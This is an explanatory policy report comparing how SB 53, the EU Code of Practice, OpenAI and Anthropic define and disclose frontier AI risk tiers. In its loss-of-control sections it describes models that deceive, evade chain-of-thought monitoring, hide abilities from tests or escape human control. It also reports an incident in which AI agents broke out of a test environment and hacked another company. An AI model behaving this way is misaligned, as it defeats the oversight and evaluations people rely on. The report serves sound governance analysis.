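# How frontier AI developers state risk levels under California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

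## What the laws ask developers to say about risk levels

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on very broad data, and people use them for many purposes. A model could cause a disaster by helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems without human direction, or escaping its developer's control. Because of rules from California and the European Union, developers now write down how they assess these risks and publish at least part of what they write.

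SB 53 (Senate Bill 53) is a California statute formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower" than that bill and describes its approach as "very light-touch", with transparency as the means to safety.

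Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, details one way to meet those duties. The European Commission calls it a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Only one of its three chapters, the one on safety and security, deals with large-scale harm, and this report calls that chapter "the Code".

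### Who has to write what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, and only these developers have duties that matter for risk levels. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report, with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not mention risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

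The Act determines which developers are covered in the EU, and they can choose whether to use the Code to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's page lists 21 signatories as of 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms for which the safety chapter has little relevance. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it has not signed. Providers that do not sign must still demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's statement of objectives.

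Both regimes call for two documents, a framework and a model report. A framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks in general, while a model report covers the risks of one model. Companies began writing frameworks before any law required them to. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The names of these documents vary, which makes them harder to find.

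| | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "Frontier AI framework", on the developer's website | "Safety and Security Framework", in full to the EU's AI Office, in summary to the public where necessary |
| Model report | "Transparency report", on the developer's website by the time of release | "Model Report", in full to the AI Office, in summary to the public where necessary |
| Further confidential filing | Summaries of risk from internal use, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Supporting documentation, to the AI Office on request |

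The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers often include the model report in a longer document called a system card, and SB 53 expressly allows this.

### Risk as probability and severity

The AI Act uses "risk" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, and the Code follows it. Recital (i) of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, refers to "the probability and severity of harm" under Article 3(2) of the Act. A statement about the size of a risk therefore has to cover both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Any such statement is a risk estimate, and risk estimates can take very different forms.

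Suppose a developer is about to release a model and considers the risk that, within a year, someone with no hacking training uses it to shut down a regional power grid. The developer could report this risk in any of the following ways.

| Form | The invented statement | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| A word | "Moderate" | Where the risk ranks among the developer's other ratings |
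| A cell in a matrix | "Probability: unlikely. Impact: high" | That the rating reflects a rare but serious event |
| A pair of ranges | "1–3% within a year of release; €200 million to €1 billion of damage" | An expected loss between €2 million and €30 million |

The expected loss in the last row is probability times damage, calculated first at the low ends of both ranges (1% of €200 million) and then at the high ends (3% of €1 billion). Readers can't do the same calculation with the matrix cell. For a blackout that would cost €500 million, the expected loss is €100 million if "unlikely" means one chance in five, but €1 million if it means one in 500. Both readings are reasonable, and only published definitions of the developer's terms could show which is right. The word "moderate" on its own is even less informative, because it could describe a probable nuisance as easily as an improbable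 catastrophe.

There is also an intermediate form, which the Code calls semi-quantitative. The developer might score the grid attack 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 out of 5 for impact, then multiply these to get 8 out of 25. The score only ranks the risk against others, so a risk that scores 16 can't be called twice as large unless someone has measured the steps of the scale.

A developer can invent "1–3%" as easily as it can choose the word "unlikely", and a percentage is of little use without the reasoning behind it. But a percentage does commit the developer to a claim that others can check, dispute or compare.

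### The Code's demand for an estimate

Signatories of the Code reach a risk estimate in stages. They identify the systemic risks that a model could pose and write scenarios for each, such as how an attacker could use a chatbot to cause a power outage. They gather information that does not depend on the model, from sources such as incident databases, forecasts or expert interviews. They test what the model can do, and they build a risk model from the scenarios and evidence. Then, under Measure 3.4, they "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk.

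This clause comes closest in either regime to requiring a number, but its next paragraph removes most of that requirement. Estimates can take the form of a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or "other adequate formats", and they may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Samwald and colleagues add three examples: a score such as "moderate" or "critical"; a matrix entry that pairs an unlikely event with a high impact; and a matrix entry that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. Only the third contains figures. A signatory that uses a one-word score can comply with the format rule without stating a separate probability. The numerical example is also incomplete, because its template "X-Y%" has no time period, so a reader couldn't tell whether a 2% chance applied to one year or to the whole life of a model.

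The Code's requirement that signatories use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods" could push them toward numerical estimates. The phrase has little effect on its own today, because Measure 3.4 names no such method. But if numerical estimation became normal among developers, a signatory that still described risk only in adjectives would find it harder to claim that its methods were state of the art. Whether numerical estimation becomes normal depends partly on the available evidence. The Code's recital on the precautionary principle states that for some systemic risks the data do not yet permit a complete assessment, and a developer in that position has a good reason to use words rather than falsely precise numbers.

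### Tiers, margins and dates

An estimate under Measure 3.4 does not by itself decide whether a model may go on the market. That decision runs through Measure 4.1, where the Code's central device is the risk tier, one band in an ordered scale for a kind of risk. Each signatory writes its own tiers. They have to meet these conditions:

- The definition is in terms of what a model can do. It may also draw on the model's propensities (what it tends to do), on risk estimates or on other metrics.
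- The tier is measurable.
- At least one tier on the scale lies beyond what the model has reached.

A developer in the grid example might define a tier as "the model can guide a person without training through every step of an attack on an industrial control system". Testers could check this by giving the model to volunteers and counting how many finish the task on a simulated plant. They would not learn from the count how many people want to black out a region, how many of them would use this model, or how often the grid's defences would stop them. Risk estimates could cover these factors, but Measure 4.1 requires tiers to include capabilities and leaves risk estimates optional.

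Because the scale must include a tier of capability the model has not reached, a developer whose model has passed the top tier has to define a higher one. For a systemic risk outside the Code's list of specified risks, a signatory may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Signatories must also explain and justify how they use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They must apply a safety margin to account for the chance that the model improves after the assessment, that testers failed to draw out everything it can do, that similar assessments have a poor record, or that users find ways around the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code doesn't specify its size. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

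Commitments 1 to 10 of the Code require each signatory to set a risk tolerance, the largest risk it will accept, but let it choose the level. A signatory could state its tolerance as a probability and an amount of damage, such as "no more than a 0.1% chance per year of damage above €1 billion". Measure 4.1 doesn't require this form, and also accepts a risk tier with a justification.

Measure 1.1 requires the framework to include the tiers, their safeguards, and estimates of when the developer expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. These estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and they may draw on surveys or on forecasts that several companies produce together. The developer must state its assumptions and uncertainties. A percentage in this part of the framework, such as "a 50% chance by the end of 2027", is a forecast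 of a capability. The chance that anyone comes to harm is a separate quantity and could be far smaller.

### From the AI Office to the public

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe each systemic risk and justify the description, including the Measure 3.4 estimates in the developer's files. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. In the grid example, the AI Office should learn how dangerous the model would be in the hands of someone who could use its full abilities, and how much danger remains in the product on sale. Most readers want to know about this remaining danger, called the residual risk.

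Under the rest of Measure 7.3, signatories give the AI Office material for checking these claims. They supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, a description of how they ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Under Measure 7.2, they also provide a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

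Signatories send all this to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the risk landscape, but it need not include the Measure 3.4 estimates, so the AI Office may not have them for up to three weeks after a release.

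The public gets much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summarised versions of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published Model Report summary must include "high-level descriptions of the systemic risk assessment results" and of the safeguards, but it need not include the estimates themselves. Signatories need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model they have already assessed. The text does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the signatory makes the initial judgement.

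### SB 53 from the statute's own text

California's statute starts from a definition of catastrophic risk that treats the two halves of risk very differently. On severity it is exact: a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident has to involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
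- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition's only requirement on probability is that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and the statute defines neither word. One developer might consider a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths material, while another might consider it negligible.

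The definition also excludes harm from information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in the value of shares. The European list of concerns is longer. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. A developer writing a document for California alone could leave out manipulation and still comply.

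Section 22757.12(a)(2) requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Each capability threshold separates one risk tier from the next. The statute allows several tiers but doesn't require them. Unlike the Code, it doesn't require that tiers be measurable or that at least one be a tier the model has not yet reached, and it doesn't mention a safety margin or dates. Because the clause says "could", a threshold that meets it marks the point at which a catastrophe becomes possible with the model's help, regardless of how likely that catastrophe is.

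The developer must then comply with its own framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Because a framework can change between two model releases, a reader has to match each model report with the version in force at the time.

Section 22757.12(c)(2) requires the transparency report to summarize the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the framework called for. The developer must publish these summaries before or at deployment. The results could include a probability if the assessment produced one. If the result was that the model did not reach the developer's threshold, a summary of that fully satisfies the clause.

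Deployment means making a model available to third parties for use, so a developer need not publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. Under section 22757.12(d), a large developer instead sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, but it need not include the internal-use assessments.

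In the opening findings of SB 53, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because voluntary practice was uneven. The law's operative clauses make reporting mandatory but do little to standardise it, since each company chooses its own thresholds, tests and way of stating results.

### No clause requires a published probability

SB 53, as signed in September 2025, does not call for a probability, in words or figures. Measure 3.4 of the Code calls for one but allows developers to express it in words. Neither SB 53 nor the Code's ten commitments set a probability of catastrophe above which a developer may not release a model.

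SB 53 may slightly discourage developers from stating risk as a number. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It also penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks. A company that writes "we keep the annual probability below 0.1%" in its framework gives the Attorney General a more definite claim to test than one that promises to keep risk "low". The good-faith exception reduces this legal risk, and there is no direct evidence that any developer has withheld a figure to avoid it.

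Because of the gap between Measure 7.3 and Measure 10.2, a signatory may have filed a full quantitative matrix with the AI Office and published a summary that replaces every figure with an adjective. The confidential report may also use only words such as "moderate", which Measure 3.4 allows. Readers therefore cannot tell from a public document without numbers whether the developer produced any or whether the regulator saw them.

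SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something specific was withheld. But a developer needs no note when it simply leaves a figure out of a summary, and since the law requires only summaries, most omissions will probably be unmarked.

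### Enforcement and guidance in late 2026

Only the California Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. Employees responsible for managing safety risks can sue separately under the statute's whistleblower rules, for instance if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition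 Law and seeks $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). None of the three accounts mentions SB 53, so they don't support treating the case as the statute's first test.

The AI Office's enforcement powers over new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the obligations began in August 2025, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose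 AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq reports that the safety questions concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It does not list risk estimates, but the AI Office can ask for any information it needs to verify compliance with Article 55 and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

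Official guidance on how to estimate a risk is harder to find. The September copy of the Commission's page on the Code lists guidelines on key concepts, sets of questions and answers, and a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office, but no document on Measure 3.4. The Taskforce has worked on related matters. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that at the third meeting the Commission discussed forecasts of when models will pass the highest tier so far reached. Digital Watch presents this as a proposal, though Measure 1.1 has contained the duty since July 2025. The newer idea, which CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* also describes, was to combine the companies' forecasts into one view of the whole industry. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright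 transparency* reports that the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with how evidence from real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment. A combined forecast would show when companies expect to build more dangerous models, but each developer would still make its own estimate, in whatever form it chose, of how likely those models are to cause a catastrophe.

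## Reading the risk tiers of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two documents on severe risk, one written to meet SB 53 and the Code and one maintained voluntarily.

| | Written for the laws | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (19 December 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) |

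The voluntary policies came first and both companies still use them, so a rating in a model report can come from either document.

### Taking a tier apart

Developers often pack a risk tier into one dense sentence about what a model can do. An example is the second tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model belongs there if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A reader can take the definition apart by looking for four things:

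- Who gets the help. Here it is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, a far larger group than trained weapons scientists.
- What the help is for. The threats are already known, so the model does not have to invent anything.
- What the help is compared with. OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
- How much people still do. The novice creates the weapon and the model assists.

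A model's uplift is the improvement it brings over a baseline. The choice of baseline is easy to overlook, and it can change the result. Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a weapons task with the tools of 2021, and 5 succeed. Another 100 are allowed to use everything freely available in 2026, including other companies' chatbots, and 15 succeed. With the new model, 20 out of 100 succeed. The model's uplift is 15 percentage points against the 2021 baseline but only 5 points against the 2026 one.

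ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so uplift measured against a 2021 baseline includes everything chatbots have added since. A developer that uses a current baseline will find less and less uplift as rival models improve, even if its own model stays just as dangerous.

### The tiers in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. Under the Code, it is the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework, so the AI Office should have a fuller version.

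OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage. According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53's definition also counts serious injuries. A chemical release that killed 10 people and seriously injured 100 would exceed the statute's threshold but not OpenAI's fatality figure. OpenAI's definition may still cover such a release, because the word "including" precedes its figures.

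The framework has three tiers for each of three kinds of risk. In shortened form, they are:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Helps about as much as public resources do, or gives material technical help to active operations that use known methods | Gives small organizations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
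| CBRN | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor uplift | Enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Has about the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, and reliably evades many kinds of detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and may escape human control without monitors noticing |

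A model in Tier 1 for cyber offense can still give material help to an attack in progress, as long as the methods are already known. One of OpenAI's examples is security advice that prolongs a hacking campaign.

Tier 2 for cyber offense covers models that help small organizations. A model reaches it if, for instance, it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, so that a small group can run more attacks than its staff could manage by hand. The baseline is the bottlenecks that exist now, with no year specified. Tier 3 is defined by what a model can do on its own with software tools, rather than by whom it helps. A model reaches it by either finding zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) or carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

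In the CBRN table, the user in Tier 3 is more skilled than the user in Tier 2 because the task is harder. As a result, no tier covers a model that gives trained biologists a large advantage in producing a known agent but is too technical for novices. Tier 1 covers only minor uplift to experts, Tier 2 concerns novices, and Tier 3 requires a novel threat or full automation.

The tiers also use different baselines: Tier 1 uses public information and search engines, with no date given, while Tier 2 uses 2021. If public information now includes capable chatbots, a new model could add little to that information and still help a novice greatly compared with 2021. The model would then meet both definitions, and OpenAI gives no rule for choosing between them.

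The upper two CBRN tiers deal with biology and chemistry, despite the category's name. OpenAI explains that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, the materials are hard to get, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It is still developing threat models (accounts of how harm could occur) for nuclear and radiological risks. A CBRN tier in a model report is therefore poor evidence about nuclear risk.

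For loss of control, the model isn't helping anyone cause harm, so the questions are instead what it could do without permission and whether people would notice. Each of OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers combines general competence with the ability to deceive. A model that matched human experts on long projects but couldn't hide anything from its monitors would meet only half of the Tier 2 definition, and the table does not show how to classify it.

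Tier 2 is also hard to test for, because a model in this tier can escape detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). If a test finds nothing, the model may lack this ability or may have used it to evade the test.

OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", but none of the three definitions refers to self-improvement. OpenAI sets separate, partly numerical thresholds for it in the Preparedness Framework.

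### The missing table for manipulation

The framework lists a fourth kind of risk, harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. It describes this risk in a single paragraph, without the table that the other three have. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it does not give a tier.

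OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. This is plausible, since an influence operation depends on accounts and audiences that don't exist in a laboratory. The Code still requires tiers for harmful manipulation, because it is on the Code's list of specified risks. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an example framework based on the Code. The framework treats manipulation as one of four primary risks and calls for tiers for every risk.

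The public text also contains no forecast of when an OpenAI model will pass the highest tier reached so far, although Measure 1.1 requires the framework to include one. The fuller version at the AI Office may contain both the forecast and the missing tiers.

### Estimates without figures

OpenAI writes that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for CBRN, cyber offense and loss of control. That phrase is nearly the same as the wording of Measure 3.4. The 20-page framework doesn't include the estimates. It gives no percentage chance of harm, no period over which harm might occur and no scale of words such as "unlikely" or "remote". Its only figures for severity are the 50 deaths and the $1 billion.

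OpenAI's framework doesn't define the terms its model reports will use, so a reader who later finds the word "low" in an OpenAI system card can't look up its meaning in the framework. Estimates for particular models belong in model reports, but a framework could define the terms used in them.

OpenAI writes in its framework that it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". This suggests that placing a model in Tier 2 is itself the estimate, which the Code's rules on format may allow. But the CBRN table, like the invented tier for grid attacks, doesn't include how many people would try to cause harm or how many would get past the safeguards.

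OpenAI's tier tables contain no metric, although OpenAI also claims to measure capabilities in numbers. It describes the cyber tiers as a system that "seeks to quantify" what models can do and provides measurable thresholds, and it writes that the CBRN tiers quantify capabilities against "uplift metrics". The boundaries between tiers depend on words such as "substantial", "meaningful", "minor" and "reasonably hardened", so two testers could agree on every result of an experiment and still disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

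Such wording is common in the industry, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Six months before the new framework, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that OpenAI did not explain how it had defined its thresholds. The new framework lists sources of advice, such as outside experts and government agencies, but doesn't explain the choice of any threshold.

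The tables may be based on unpublished numbers. OpenAI sets levels of test performance in advance, and a model that reaches one may have crossed a threshold. For example, an internal rule might be "investigate further if the model answers 70% of these laboratory questions correctly". OpenAI's claim to quantify capabilities could be true of such rules, but the framework doesn't name the tests or give the levels. The 70% would also be a share of questions answered correctly, not the probability of an attack.

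### How OpenAI assigns a tier

OpenAI's process for deciding whether a model has reached a new tier runs roughly as follows:

1. Before deployment, staff run tests that they can repeat cheaply and at scale. The tests are proxies, meaning that they measure something related to the dangerous ability and easier to observe.
2. A poor result on some of these tests can help rule out the new tier. A good result does not prove that the model has reached it.
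3. To check the results, OpenAI also considers slower evidence. This includes red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behavior out of the model, and demanding evaluations by third parties.
4. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how sound the tests were.

The last step has an advantage over a fixed cut-off because it lets OpenAI discount flawed test results, which can overstate or understate risk. But OpenAI could use the same discretion to discount results it finds unwelcome. The framework does not assign weights to the evidence or explain what happens when test scores and experts disagree, so an outsider with all the test results could not work out the tier from the published text.

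OpenAI also says that, "out of an abundance of caution", it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. It gives this as a past example of the safety margins it applies and doesn't promise to do the same every time.

This practice gives the same tier two possible meanings. Suppose OpenAI's evaluators think there is a 90% chance that one model can give novices meaningful help with a pathogen, and a 15% chance that another can. If 15% is too high for them to rule out the capability, both models go into Tier 2. The reader has to check the model report for phrases such as "we are treating the model as" or "we cannot rule out", which indicate a precautionary classification.

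Precaution could strongly affect the loss-of-control tiers. Once testers suspect that a model can hide its abilities, a clean test result no longer rules much out. A company that applied precaution consistently would then have to move its strongest models up a tier because it had lost confidence in its tests.

After assigning a model a tier, OpenAI considers its residual risk before deciding whether to release it, taking account of "the scale and probability of harm" and of the safeguards. The company will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the framework doesn't specify those levels or attach particular safeguards to particular tiers.

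### High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 2 of the Preparedness Framework among twelve such policies. That version, which OpenAI published in April 2025, has two levels: High, for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open up unprecedented ones.

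The upper tiers of the Frontier Governance Framework largely repeat these levels:

| | Tier 2 compared with High | Tier 3 compared with Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Nearly the same wording, but Tier 2 adds that small organizations get the uplift | The same two abilities |
| Biological and chemical | The same test, with novices and a 2021 baseline | The same two routes |
| Loss of control | No direct match: High concerns how far a model speeds up AI research | No direct match: Critical concerns fully automated AI research |

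Readers can treat a "High" cybersecurity rating in an OpenAI system card as roughly Tier 2. This is an inference from the wording, since the Frontier Governance Framework has no conversion table. Tier 1 covers models below High and has no named counterpart. For loss of control, a rating in one document can't be converted into a rating in the other.

The two documents also define harm on different scales. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The corresponding figures in the Frontier Governance Framework are 50 deaths and $1 billion, and OpenAI acknowledges there that its two definitions of catastrophic risk may differ. Both documents use almost the same sentence about novices and pathogens as the threshold, so readers can't tell from that sentence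 alone how large an event OpenAI has in mind.

SB 53 took effect almost five months before OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, and that document does not mention a predecessor. The Preparedness Framework probably served as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune described these commitments as legally binding under SB 53. They came from the Preparedness Framework, which was OpenAI's safety framework at the time. The report is evidence of how outsiders understood the framework's legal status, but it is weaker evidence than a statement by OpenAI designating it as its SB 53 framework would be.

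It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has revised either document since August 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a difference between its copies of the Frontier Governance Framework page from 10 and 12 July 2026. This is a reason to check for a new version, but even a corrected typo could produce such a record. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material update, so the changelog is the first place to check when reading a later model report.

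### What Anthropic discloses about its compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework is on Anthropic's trust portal, a site for its security and compliance documents. The details below come from Anthropic's descriptions of the framework, not from the framework itself.

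In the December announcement, Anthropic listed three areas: cyber offense, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By 23 July 2026, the list on its Transparency Hub, where Anthropic summarizes its safety practices, also included harmful manipulation. The framework now covers the same four areas as OpenAI's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 confirms that the framework serves both SB 53 and the Code.

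Anthropic describes a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities" in these areas, so the tiers concern what models can do, as the Code requires. The descriptions do not specify how many tiers there are, whom the model would have to help, which baseline applies, or whether the framework mentions likelihood. Determining whether Anthropic states a probability in the framework would require reading the text on the portal.

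The company's other document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is much easier to examine. Anthropic (2026) calls it a voluntary framework, and it differs from the Frontier Compliance Framework in several ways that matter to a reader:

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compliance with SB 53, the Code and other rules | Anthropic's own view of best practice |
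| Risks covered | Cyber offense; CBRN; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Form | Tiers | Separate thresholds |

The two documents also have different legal weight. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its own framework, and that duty applies to the compliance document. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would not automatically violate that duty, though the ban on misleading statements could still apply.

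The phrase "catastrophic risk" has different meanings in SB 53 and Anthropic's policy. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, reserves the phrase for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and leaves SB 53's thresholds to separate compliance frameworks. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under the statute but might not be one under the policy. If Anthropic calls catastrophic risk "low" in the policy's sense, readers can't assume that it also considers the risk of an incident on that scale low.

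The public still mostly sees the voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The Claude Opus 5 system card mentions the compliance framework in its introduction, but its main risk chapter reports "RSP evaluations", and its table of contents lists no chapter on the framework's tiers. The card has a separate chapter on cyber abilities, for which the RSP has no threshold.

### Thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy

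The policy has changed a great deal since Anthropic introduced it in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the first version matched capability levels to required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. In an appendix to version 3.1, Anthropic explains that it now uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) more narrowly, to describe the safeguards on existing models. "ASL-3" in a system card therefore refers to a set of safeguards, not a level of danger.

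The four questions for a tier also work on Anthropic's thresholds, and they bring out how much a threshold can move in a few months. The one for novel chemical and biological weapons read quite differently in February and July 2026:

| | Version 3.0 (24 February) | Version 3.4 (8 July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
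| What for | Weapons that could do damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Weapons that could do damage comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| What the model contributes | Significant help | A substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |

According to its changelog, Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.3, on 26 May, to track the threat of concern more closely. A model now has to replace a rare specialist, which sounds harder than giving significant help, but the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. A verdict that a model "does not cross the threshold" therefore meant something different in July than in April. Anthropic also measures uplift against a 2023 baseline, while OpenAI uses 2021, so similar statements from the two companies do not refer to the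 same uplift.

The threshold for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) depends on how a system is deployed as well as what it can do, whereas OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers describe only the model. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for independent action and concealment. The same model could meet it inside an AI company, where it might influence how its successors are trained, but not as a chatbot without such access.

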